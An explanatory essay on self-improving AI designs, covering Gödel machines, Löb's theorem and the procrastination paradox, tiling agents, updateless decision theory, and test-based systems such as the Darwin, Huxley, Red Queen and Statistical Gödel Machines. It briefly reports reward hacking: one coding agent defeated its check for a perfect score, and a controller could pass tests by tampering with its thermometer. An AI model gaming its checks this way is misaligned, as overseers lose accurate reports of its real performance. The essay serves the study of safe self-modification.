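If a Gödel machine goes a month without rewriting itself, its designer cannot tell why from its behaviour, because it just keeps running its initial software. The usefulness of a rewrite may depend on something unprovable, like the consistency of the axiom system A. A may also lack a fact that the designer could supply, or the search may need more time. No program can distinguish these cases in general, because no program can decide which statements are provable in a consistent system with enough arithmetic, but the designer can often find out in a particular case.

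The designer can test whether the axioms are too weak by looking for an imaginary world in which they all hold but the rewrite does not help. In the first greenhouse, a world where the air stays at 5 degrees whatever the machine does satisfied every axiom, so the rewrite could not be proved useful. The designer can also use the imaginary world to see which axiom to add.

Mathematical axioms can also be too weak. One example involves a sequence that starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0.

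Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Suppose a customer will choose any starting number and award the machine a point when the sequence it computes reaches 0. Even with an endless life, a machine that has only Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a program for computing these sequences will always earn the point, but a machine that has the axioms of set theory can.

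A also lacks an axiom in the original button example, but adding the axiom "A is consistent" leaves a new button that the machine cannot prove it should press. Set theory, by contrast, settles the question about Goodstein's sequences for every starting number. If each added axiom leaves another gap of the same kind, the designer is probably dealing with incompleteness rather than an oversight.

If the machine can prove a rewrite useful in smaller versions of a problem but not in the full version, its axioms are probably strong enough and it is short of time. Suppose the proof takes 1,000 lines for a life of 10 cycles, 4,000 lines for 20 cycles and 16,000 lines for 40. Each doubling of the lifetime makes the proof four times as long. If this continues, a life of a million cycles needs a proof of 10^13 lines, so the machine needs a shorter argument or a much better proof searcher.

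### What better theorem provers can do

By Hutter's analysis, checking a 1,000-bit proof (125 characters of text) takes about a million steps, while finding it by brute force takes about 10^307 steps.

When asked whether automated theorem proving was too hard, Schmidhuber pointed to the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof depends heavily on computers, but people devised the argument and used the computer to work through its many cases. Georges Gonthier later produced a version in which the proof assistant Coq checks every step.

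Theorem provers have become far more capable by late 2026. AI systems can write long proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks each step. A designer could use such a system as the initial proof searcher, because a valid proof is equally reliable no matter what found it.

A better prover mainly helps when time is short. It cannot find a proof that does not exist or supply a missing fact about the greenhouse. Success in mathematics also may not carry over to target theorems. Mathematicians work from axioms that many people have studied for decades, while a target theorem depends on a designer's new description of one machine and its surroundings. Proving it also requires an argument about what the machine's own searcher might do later.

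### What the designer can change

Strengthening A helps most when the axioms lack a fact that the designer knows, but it can also save time. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to A so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch. If these theorems already follow from A, adding them carries no new risk. A new statement about the world or about A's consistency can shorten proofs much more, but if it is false or contradicts A, the machine may install harmful rewrites.

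The designer can instead restrict the rewrites, for example to a fixed list of changes such as moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. The designer proves once that every change on the list preserves the outputs and saves instructions, and the machine then only has to check that a proposed rewrite fits one of the patterns. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check because it concerns the text of the program. But the lever machine could never learn to press every 2 cycles instead of every 10 this way, since that changes its outputs.

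Simplifying u can remove the hardest questions from the target theorem. If u rewards a program for still running after a million steps, rather than for never halting, the machine can check this by running the program. But this changes the objective, because a program that halts one step later now receives the full reward.

The designer can also choose a u whose values are easier to compare. A program can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, and every statement about real numbers that uses both. The comparison in the lever example, 390 × 3 > 12 + 380 × 3, needs only addition, since multiplying by 3 is repeated addition. Real numbers are a natural choice for temperatures and energy costs.

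Statements about whole numbers that use both addition and multiplication are harder to decide. The equation x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many solutions in real numbers but none in whole numbers, and a theorem completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970 shows that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. A simpler u does not avoid this difficulty entirely, because the machine can compare 1,170 with 1,152 automatically but still has to prove that these numbers describe what the new and old programs will do. Reasoning about programs in general requires enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.

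## Approving a successor that reasons from the same axioms

Most of the rewrites that Schmidhuber hopes for leave the machine with a proof searcher. The new program will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, so the machine must decide in advance whether those proofs will lead to anything good. A person would argue that the new program uses the same axioms, that the axioms are true, and that whatever the program proves useful will therefore be useful. A Gödel machine would have to derive this argument from its axioms, A, but Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, prevents this.

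Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They study *tiling* agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "A proves P". To trust the proofs of a successor that uses A, the machine seems to need the following statement for every P that the successor might prove:

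□P → P

For a proof system A, □P → P means that if A proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem states that if A proves □P → P for some sentence P, then A also proves P. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can trust itself only "when it already knows the answer".

The proof needs three facts, which hold for any A with enough arithmetic to check its own proofs:

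- If A proves P, then A proves □P.
- A proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- A proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L that A proves equivalent to "□L → P". Informally, L means "if A proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose A proves □P → P.

1. A proves that L implies □L → P. By the first two facts, A also proves □L → □(□L → P).
2. By the second fact, A proves □L → (□□L → □P).
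3. By the third fact, A proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
4. Combining this with □P → P, A proves □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so A proves L.
6. By the first fact, A proves □L.
7. From lines 4 and 6, A proves P.

The argument works for any P. If A contained the axiom □P → P for every P, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1 and the claim that running the fan warms the greenhouse. Choosing 0 = 1 as P gives the second incompleteness theorem, because "if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to A being consistent. A consistent A can therefore prove □P → P only for sentences it can already prove, which does not help with proofs that the successor has yet to find.

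### An obviously safe rewrite that the machine refuses

Suppose the agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, which departs from its fallback policy only with a proof, runs a greenhouse. Its fallback keeps the air in range for 60 cycles out of 100. It considers a successor with the same design and the same axioms, but with a better fallback that manages 70. A designer could justify the change in three steps:

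1. The new fallback is at least as good as the old one.
2. The successor departs from its fallback only if it has proved that another action is at least as good.
3. Whatever the successor has proved is true.

The agent can derive the first step from its axioms about the greenhouse and the second from the successor's code. The third step is □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), where P compares an action with the fallback. Without this third step, the agent cannot rule out that the successor will prove a falsehood and open the vent on a frosty night, so it keeps the fallback, even though the fallback is worse.

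Fallenstein and Soares already include a chance that the world interferes with the agent's workings, and they assign that outcome its own utility, so drawing the boundary between machine and world differently would not help.

The designer could add the third step as an axiom. An axiom system can use self-reference to assert the truth of its own theorems, but by Löb's theorem such a system is inconsistent. It would prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst policy, and the agent would then accept any suggestion.

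### A button that nobody presses

This failure does not depend on the details of formal logic. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it ever presses a certain button, however late, and 0 if it never does. Its fallback is to press immediately. It waits only if it has proved that waiting is at least as good, and after waiting it faces the same choice with the same code. If the agent assumes that its later proofs will be true, it can argue as follows:

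1. If it waits now, it will either press or wait in the next cycle.
2. If it presses then, the utility is 1.
3. If it waits then, it will have proved that waiting is at least as good as pressing, which is worth 1.
4. What it proves is true, so it will press in some later cycle.
5. The utility is therefore 1 in either case, and waiting now is as good as pressing now.

The agent therefore waits. The same argument applies in every later cycle, so the agent never presses the button and its utility is 0. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, after people who always plan to do work later.

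With ordinary axioms the agent cannot prove the fourth step, so it falls back on pressing the button and earns 1. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox here, and anyone who removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox some other way.

The designer can also prevent the paradox by changing the objective. If pressing in cycle t is worth 0.9^(t−1), pressing in cycle 1 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the argument for waiting fails. A deadline also works, because if presses after cycle 10 don't count, an agent that has waited until cycle 10 has no later version to rely on.

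### Whether the Gödel machine is caught

A Gödel machine only has to prove that switching to a successor is better than keeping its current program. Either choice may leave it with a proof searcher that uses the same axioms, A, so doubts about A's theorems affect both options and may cancel out.

Fallenstein and Soares nevertheless conclude that the obstacle applies. In their terms, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. A cannot prove its own consistency. If A is inconsistent, the searcher may "prove" any program useful and may happen to pick the best one. The machine cannot rule out that remaining a Gödel machine leads to the best program, so it cannot prove that switching is strictly better.

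This problem can keep a Gödel machine from ever pressing the button. Suppose the machine lives forever, its initial program presses the button only if rewritten to do so, and a switchprog would press it immediately, which makes switching worth 1. To prove that staying is worth less, A must prove that the searcher will never install another program that presses the button. But if A were inconsistent, an exhaustive search would eventually find a proof in favour of such a program. Proving that this never happens would therefore prove A consistent, which a consistent A cannot do, so the machine never installs the switchprog.

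Relaxing the target theorem from > to ≥ solves this case. No option can be worth more than 1, so switching is at least as good as staying, and the proof takes a line or two. The strict version also works if delay lowers expected utility. For example, if the button has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking before the next cycle, any later press is worth at most 0.999.

The lever proof worked for a similar reason. Waiting was worth at most 1,152 points whatever program took over in cycle 241, even if a contradiction in A had led the searcher to it. A switchprog that installs the faster policy and deletes the searcher earns exactly 1,170 points, so the machine can approve it without assuming that A's later theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares's argument is therefore too general for Schmidhuber's machine. In their model the fallback takes effect at the same moment as the rewrite, so there is no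 delay to use in a proof.

Suppose the lever machine instead considers a switchprog that installs the same policy but keeps the searcher, which may make further rewrites from cycle 601 on. The new policy earns 570 points in cycles 221 to 600, and another 600 by cycle 1,000 if nothing replaces it. No program can press the lever faster, so a searcher with true axioms would never find a strictly better policy and would leave this one alone. A cannot prove in general that the searcher will do so, because a contradiction in A could justify replacing the policy with one that does nothing. Without some further argument, the machine can count on only 570 points, which is less than 1,152, so it rejects the rewrite. The obstacle therefore favours rewrites that end the machine's self-improvement.

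Since the machine's life is finite, A can in principle supply the further argument. The searcher can write only a limited number of symbols in 400 cycles, and A can prove that no proof within that limit leads to a contradiction or a false comparison. As with bounded consistency, however, this proof may need to be nearly as long as the proofs it covers.

Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch. Suppose A can prove, for all large k at once, that a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then, for every large enough k, A proves the statement with a proof of length at most k.

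The bounded theorem can lead programs to cooperate. The paper considers a program that cooperates in a game if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, such a proof would make its conclusion true, because both copies would find it and cooperate. By the bounded theorem, the proof exists for large enough k. But a consistent A can prove that its proofs never lead to 0 = 1 only for proofs up to one particular length at a time. If it could prove this for all lengths at once, the same theorem would produce a proof of 0 = 1.

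Some rewrites can keep the searcher without any such argument. Suppose the machine loses 3 points for each thermometer reading, and a rewrite reduces the loss to 2 without changing the result or the timing. If no other part of the machine reads the changed code, the searcher goes through the same steps with or without the rewrite and installs the same programs in the same cycles. Whether those programs are good or bad, they affect the score equally in both cases, so the two cases differ only in the points lost on readings.

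A faster searcher is different because it changes when the later rewrites happen. Improvements arrive sooner if A's theorems are true, but damage may too if some are false. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof was doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The proof is easy if the reward axioms subtract reward for each instruction and the machine leaves the saved time unused. If the benefit is meant to come from finding more rewrites, the machine needs a reason to expect those rewrites to be good, so it again needs □P → P.

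*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate" and shows that no certifier can correctly judge every proposed modification relative to its base program.

### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem does not stop a system from proving that the theorems of a weaker system are true. Fallenstein and Soares describe a repair based on this fact, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. T₀ is the set theory ZFC. For every formula P, T₁ adds the axiom that if T₀ proves P, then P is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

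After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can no longer approve anything in this way. In the button example, the T₇ agent waits because it can argue that its T₆ successor will either press the button or have a true proof that waiting is fine. The agents with T₆ to T₁ do the same. The T₀ agent has no weaker system to hand over to, so it presses the button. This repair puts no restrictions on the utility function, because the added axioms cover every formula. However, the designer has to accept stronger mathematics, because the usual argument that these systems are consistent assumes that a very large infinite set, called a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists.

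A designer who does not want to go beyond ZFC can give the successor only some of the ZFC axioms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC has infinitely many axioms and can prove the consistency of any finite set of them. A machine that uses all of ZFC could verify the consistency of a successor that uses only the first thousand axioms. If those axioms include basic arithmetic, this guarantees that the successor's theorems of the form "no whole number has property P" are true. The successor has only finitely many axioms and cannot prove its own consistency in this way.

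Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each system proves that certain theorems of the next are true. These theorems must have the form "for every t, a certain condition holds", where a program can check the condition for any given t. If the environment is computable, "up to cycle t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition.

This requires the designer to write the objective in a particular way. The exactly calculable discounted rewards that made consistency nearly enough for the optimality theorem also qualify, because they turn the comparison of two programs into a "for every" statement. The objective that led to the procrastination paradox, "the agent presses the button in some cycle", does not qualify, because no finite record can refute it. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent presses the button by cycle 1,000", would make it acceptable.

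### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Perhaps the machine should act as soon as it learns that a proof exists, even if it can't derive the conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) examines this idea with a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs from the same axioms. When the assistant reports that it has proved P, the machine can infer that P is provable (□P) but can't infer P itself. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be.

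A simple change to the rule for acting lets the machine approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The machine accepts □P ("P is provable") wherever it would accept P. It can then also act when it can prove that a proof of P exists but the proof is too long to write out. But the machine may be able to prove "P or □P" without being able to prove either half, and the rule then doesn't let it act, even though either half would justify the same action.

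The machine may also prove that A can prove each of infinitely many cases, yet be unable to prove the general statement. For example, A can prove that for every n, A proves "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". If n isn't such a code, a mechanical check shows this, and if it is, A is inconsistent and proves everything. If the machine could always infer "every case is true" from "A proves each case", A would prove its own consistency.

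Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that someone has a perfect rational justification for asserting. Its axioms let the system infer "P is assertible" from P, but not P from "P is assertible". The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it avoids Löb's theorem because it does not infer from this that they are true. Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetic axioms are true, the extended system cannot prove that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

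This approach has two drawbacks. The system cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, so it cannot use some familiar forms of argument. The designer also has to build the machine to act when it proves that a target theorem is assertible, so the step from "assertible" to "true" happens in the design rather than in the proof. The guarantee covers sentences of arithmetic, so the designer must also encode the comparison of utilities as a statement about whole numbers.

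If a successor acts on a proof that P is assertible, its parent can conclude only that "P is assertible" is assertible. A parent that accepts up to five layers of assertibility can therefore approve a successor that accepts up to four but, by this argument, not an exact copy of itself. The limit falls with each successor, which is another form of the countdown.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief instead. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they are confident only in particular beliefs for which they have strong evidence. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in this logic. But a Gödel machine can't simply adopt it, because the three facts behind Löb's theorem follow from the machine's ability to check proofs. The designer would need a notion of belief separate from provability in A, and a rule for when such a belief justifies a rewrite.

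### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent might then approve a successor because it expects the successor to do well, without a proof that it will. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

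*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

Ordinary expected utility maximizers can fail this test. In one example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the agent receives $100 only if it would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on the coin refuses. Before the flip, it would therefore like to modify itself into an agent that pays.

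Demski and colleagues study *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to modify itself. In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one response at a time, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses a complete policy, a list of responses to all possible observations.

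The result for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, fairness, which means that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that modifies the agent then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already fixed its whole policy doesn't need to trust anyone. They want results that satisfy the *Vingean Principle*, which requires that the agent be able to approve a successor without predicting what the successor will do.

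UDT 1.0 comes closer to this but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or green button in each of two rounds. The agent is told which round it is in, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks it is 80% likely to press red in the other round, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. It would choose to modify itself to guarantee green in both rounds.

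The main theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases and shows that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later acting in the same way anyway.
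- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* The agent expects its later choice of the best action to be worth at least as much as the best specific action it can evaluate now.

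The last assumption is the most demanding. Suppose an agent estimates that two possible later actions are worth 8 and 5. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its later self will miscalculate and choose the worse one, it expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 from leaving the choice open, so it would rather modify itself to force the better action. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent expects at least 8 from leaving the choice open. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle. The theorem also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which raise problems of self-reference that the theorem does not resolve.

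They suggest *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, as a basis for more realistic results. But the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost arbitrary, and UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. They offer only conjectures about how to fix this.

These theorems give conditions under which an agent will not modify itself. A Gödel machine needs a reason to approve a change, such as faster search, but the agents in the theorems would gain nothing from faster search because they find the best action by definition. The fairness assumption also restricts the utility function. One that penalizes each instruction or rewards particular memory contents violates the assumption, since two programs with the same outward behaviour can then receive different utilities.

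*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later set of web notes, tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. According to the notes, if the agent may underestimate its later choice by up to ε, it won't prefer any self-modification over staying unchanged by more than ε. In the example with 8 and 5, ε is 0.3. The notes also describe a learning agent whose average error tends to zero. They appear to be informal work that no journal has reviewed.

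Learning also requires assumptions. In an example from the notes, action 1 is worth 0.9 if the response to a second observation is favourable and 0.2 if it is unfavourable, while action 2 is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases. Action 1 is better under either response. But if the agent believes that the response will be unfavourable if it chooses action 1 and favourable if it chooses action 2, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and chooses action 2. The notes rule this out by assuming that the two responses are independent, that a certain ranking of actions holds, or that the agent keeps exploring.

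An average error of zero in the long run still allows individual mistakes. This is acceptable for an agent that faces the same choice thousands of times with bounded rewards. But a Gödel machine's rewrite can be permanent, and Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences. If the greenhouse machine mistakenly installs a program that ignores all later evidence, its average error will not return to zero.

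## Accepting rewrites on measured results instead of proofs

A program that adopts rewrites because they scored well in a test does not have to trust its successor's proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. It also needs no axioms about its hardware or environment. Its objective must be measurable, whereas a Gödel machine's objective must be expressible as a formula in its axiom system.

An objective can be measurable without being formalizable, and vice versa. A gardener can taste tomatoes and score them from 1 to 10, although nobody has a formula for taste. "This program never halts" has a short formula, but no test can confirm it, because every test ends after finitely many steps.

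Tests can catch mistakes that a proof would carry over from the axioms. In the miswired greenhouse, the machine proved that output 1 warms the air. If it had tried its new program for one cold night and compared the temperatures, it would have rejected the rewrite. But a program that puts the thermometer in a flask of lukewarm water would pass the test, just as it could be proved useful, so testing does not solve the delusion box problem.

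A test also covers less than a target theorem, which applies to the rest of the machine's life. The test compares two programs only on a sample of tasks, and the result may be due to luck.

### Undoing rewrites that did not pay off

Schmidhuber developed the *success-story algorithm* in the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine. It lets a program change itself without justifying the changes first and checks later whether they increased its reward. The average reward per cycle since the first surviving rewrite must be higher than the average since the start, the average since the second must be higher than the average since the first, and so on. If any of these comparisons fails, the algorithm undoes the most recent rewrite and checks again.

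Suppose the lever machine rewrites itself at cycles 100 and 200. It earns 50 points in the first 100 cycles, 100 in the next 100 and 60 in the 100 after that. At cycle 300, the average is 0.7 points per cycle since the start, 0.8 since the first rewrite and 0.6 since the second. The algorithm therefore undoes the second rewrite and keeps the first. The averages include time spent on learning, so a slow search has to gain enough points to make up for the time it takes.

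The algorithm can credit a rewrite for good results that came from luck, such as a week of sunshine in the greenhouse. Later checks may correct this error because the averages keep changing. But if a rewrite leads the machine to remove its own power cable, the machine shuts down and cannot undo the rewrite.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine apply tests to programs built around large language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites that code but cannot change the language model or the procedure that chooses which agents to develop further.

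The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, preferring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks.

A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not beat its parent. This condition is deliberately much weaker than Schmidhuber's, because a poor agent may lead to a good one. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

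After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. This supports their assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting itself.

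The gains partly carried over to other conditions. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. In the search on Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Selection probably explains some of this difference, since the search picked the agent that happened to do best on those 50 tasks.

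In a separate experiment with a different objective, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem.

The Darwin machine chooses which agents to develop largely by their own scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question the assumption that high-scoring agents produce good descendants. Their system also rewrites the code of coding agents, but it chooses which agent to rewrite next by the pooled results of that agent and all its descendants. The pooled success rate is called the agent's *clade metaproductivity*, from *clade*, the biologist Julian Huxley's word for an ancestor and all its descendants.

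For example, suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 5 each, while agent B solves 4 and its children solve 8 and 9. The pooled rate is 16/30, or 53%, for A and 21/30, or 70%, for B. The Huxley machine would usually continue from B, although A itself scores higher. It adds some randomness so that it also tries branches with few results.

Scoring an agent by its descendants resembles the original Gödel machine's design, because a target theorem also credits a rewrite with everything the new program will do later, including further rewrites. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), anyone who knew the exact clade metaproductivity of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, as long as the evaluation criterion stayed fixed. The Huxley machine only estimates this metaproductivity from the descendants it has already tested.

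The search uses a different rule to choose which agent to return at the end. It picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its own success rate, such as the 5th percentile of the rates that are plausible given its results. An agent that solved 80 of 100 tasks gets an estimate of about 73%, and one that solved 9 of 10 gets about 64%, so the search returns the first.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley machine as solving 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%). With so few tasks, chance could easily move the result by six points in either direction. The machine also used a different language model from the Darwin machine, so the two results do not show which selection method is better. A later system reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks with another model.

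### Letting the evaluator change

Many tasks have no benchmark. A computer can run tests on a program but not on a scientific paper, so someone or something has to judge the paper. If the judge is a program that never changes, the program writing the papers can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The Red Queen machine therefore improves the evaluators as well. One codebase contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade them, and another agent that edits both. Only the code that runs the search and keeps the scores is fixed.

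The search is divided into epochs, and a single frozen evaluator grades all the work in each one. Meanwhile, the search develops possible replacements for the evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The evaluator with the best result on this set is used for the next epoch. The search then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one cannot be added together.

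A new evaluator amounts to a new utility function for the agents it grades. A Gödel machine could adopt a new evaluator only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function, u. The Red Queen machine relies on the known answers instead of a proof, so a mistake in those answers can affect every later evaluator.

In the coding experiments, ordinary software tests still scored the agents, and an evolving code reviewer provided a second score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search. The agent from a Huxley-style search without the evolving reviewer solved 75.0%, and the same language model in a simple standard program solved 68.8%. On Polyglot, the comparison was 71.7% against 69.9%.

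Iacob and colleagues tested paper writing with a panel of four AI reviewers. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by a writer developed with a fixed evaluator. The search that produced the best Red Queen writer used about five times as much computation as the fixed-evaluator search, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with roughly equal computation. One of the four reviewers also came from the Red Queen search, but without it the rates were 43.7% and 25.7%, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unknown whether human experts would prefer those by the Red Queen writers.

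The fixed reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, the search began rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. It found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and matched the known decisions on 80% of papers, though the lenient reviewer had matched more of them. The correction assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

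### A budget for mistaken rewrites

A program that tests enough rewrites will eventually accept a useless one by luck. If each useless rewrite has a 5% chance of passing its test, and the program tests 40 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this chance for the whole series of rewrites.

The designer first chooses a total error budget, such as 0.05, and divides it among the attempts to confirm a rewrite. The first attempt might get 0.025, the second 0.0125, the third 0.00625 and so on, so the parts never add up to more than 0.05 however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances of the individual mistakes, so the program has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a rewrite that fails to improve it. This holds even if the choice of later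 rewrites depends on earlier results.

Rejected rewrites use up the budget too. If the program rejects the first two rewrites, it still tests the third at only 0.00625. If rejections didn't count, the program could keep testing at 0.025 until a useless rewrite passed.

Later tests therefore need more evidence. Suppose each test runs the old and new programs on the same randomly chosen task and records the difference between their scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If the new program is better by μ on average, the following number of tasks is enough to accept it with probability at least 1 − β when the attempt may use α of the budget:

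n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

The table compares halving with one of the schedules that Wu and colleagues suggest, in which attempt k gets 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The results are for a gain of 5 percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting it.

| Attempt | Share with halving | Tasks needed | Share with 0.05/(k(k + 1)) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 9,500 | 0.025 | 9,500 |
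| 10 | 0.00005 | 17,400 | 0.00045 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^(−32) | 80,300 | 0.000005 | 20,100 |

Other tests may need fewer tasks, but halving is a poor choice for a program likely to try many rewrites. In either case, confirming a small improvement takes many tasks, because the required number quadruples when μ is half as large.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- *A fixed utility.* The program's utility is its average score on tasks from one fixed distribution, and neither the scoring rule nor the distribution changes.
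- *Valid evidence.* The program chooses the rewrite before it draws the tasks that confirm it, and the statistical test suits the way it draws them.
- *A share set in advance.* The program fixes each attempt's part of the budget before it sees the results, and a restart does not reset the count.
- *The right object.* The program installs exactly what it tested. A test of one trained model does not show that the training method will produce a good model next time.
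- *A protected gate.* No rewrite can change the evaluator, its data or the record of the budget.

Under these assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted rewrite raises the utility. The method does not guarantee that the program will find any such rewrite, and a program that rejects every rewrite satisfies the 95% bound trivially. The target theorem also compares a rewrite with what the old program might find later, which this method does not do.

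Because of the first assumption, the guarantee cannot be applied across the Red Queen machine's changes of evaluator, and the last assumption prevents a program from rewriting all of itself. A greenhouse controller that passes its tests in July may fail in January because the distribution of tasks has changed.

Wu and colleagues simulated a program that looks for better settings for a numerical calculation, to see how often a simple test accepts changes that did better only by luck. One version adopted any change that did better on a sample of eight tasks. In 76.5% of runs at one accuracy level, this version adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

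### Keeping the program able to learn

Some rewrites raise the score on the available data by making the program so flexible that it can no longer learn much from the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, derive a condition that prevents this.

They use a standard measure of flexibility, the *VC dimension*. It is the largest number of examples that a family of prediction rules can label "yes" or "no" in every possible way. Suppose a greenhouse controller decides whether to open the vent by the sign of a polynomial in the temperature. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can match any labels on d + 1 different temperatures, and the VC dimension is d + 1. With degree 99, the controller can fit 100 past decisions perfectly even if someone made them by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict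 the next decision correctly.

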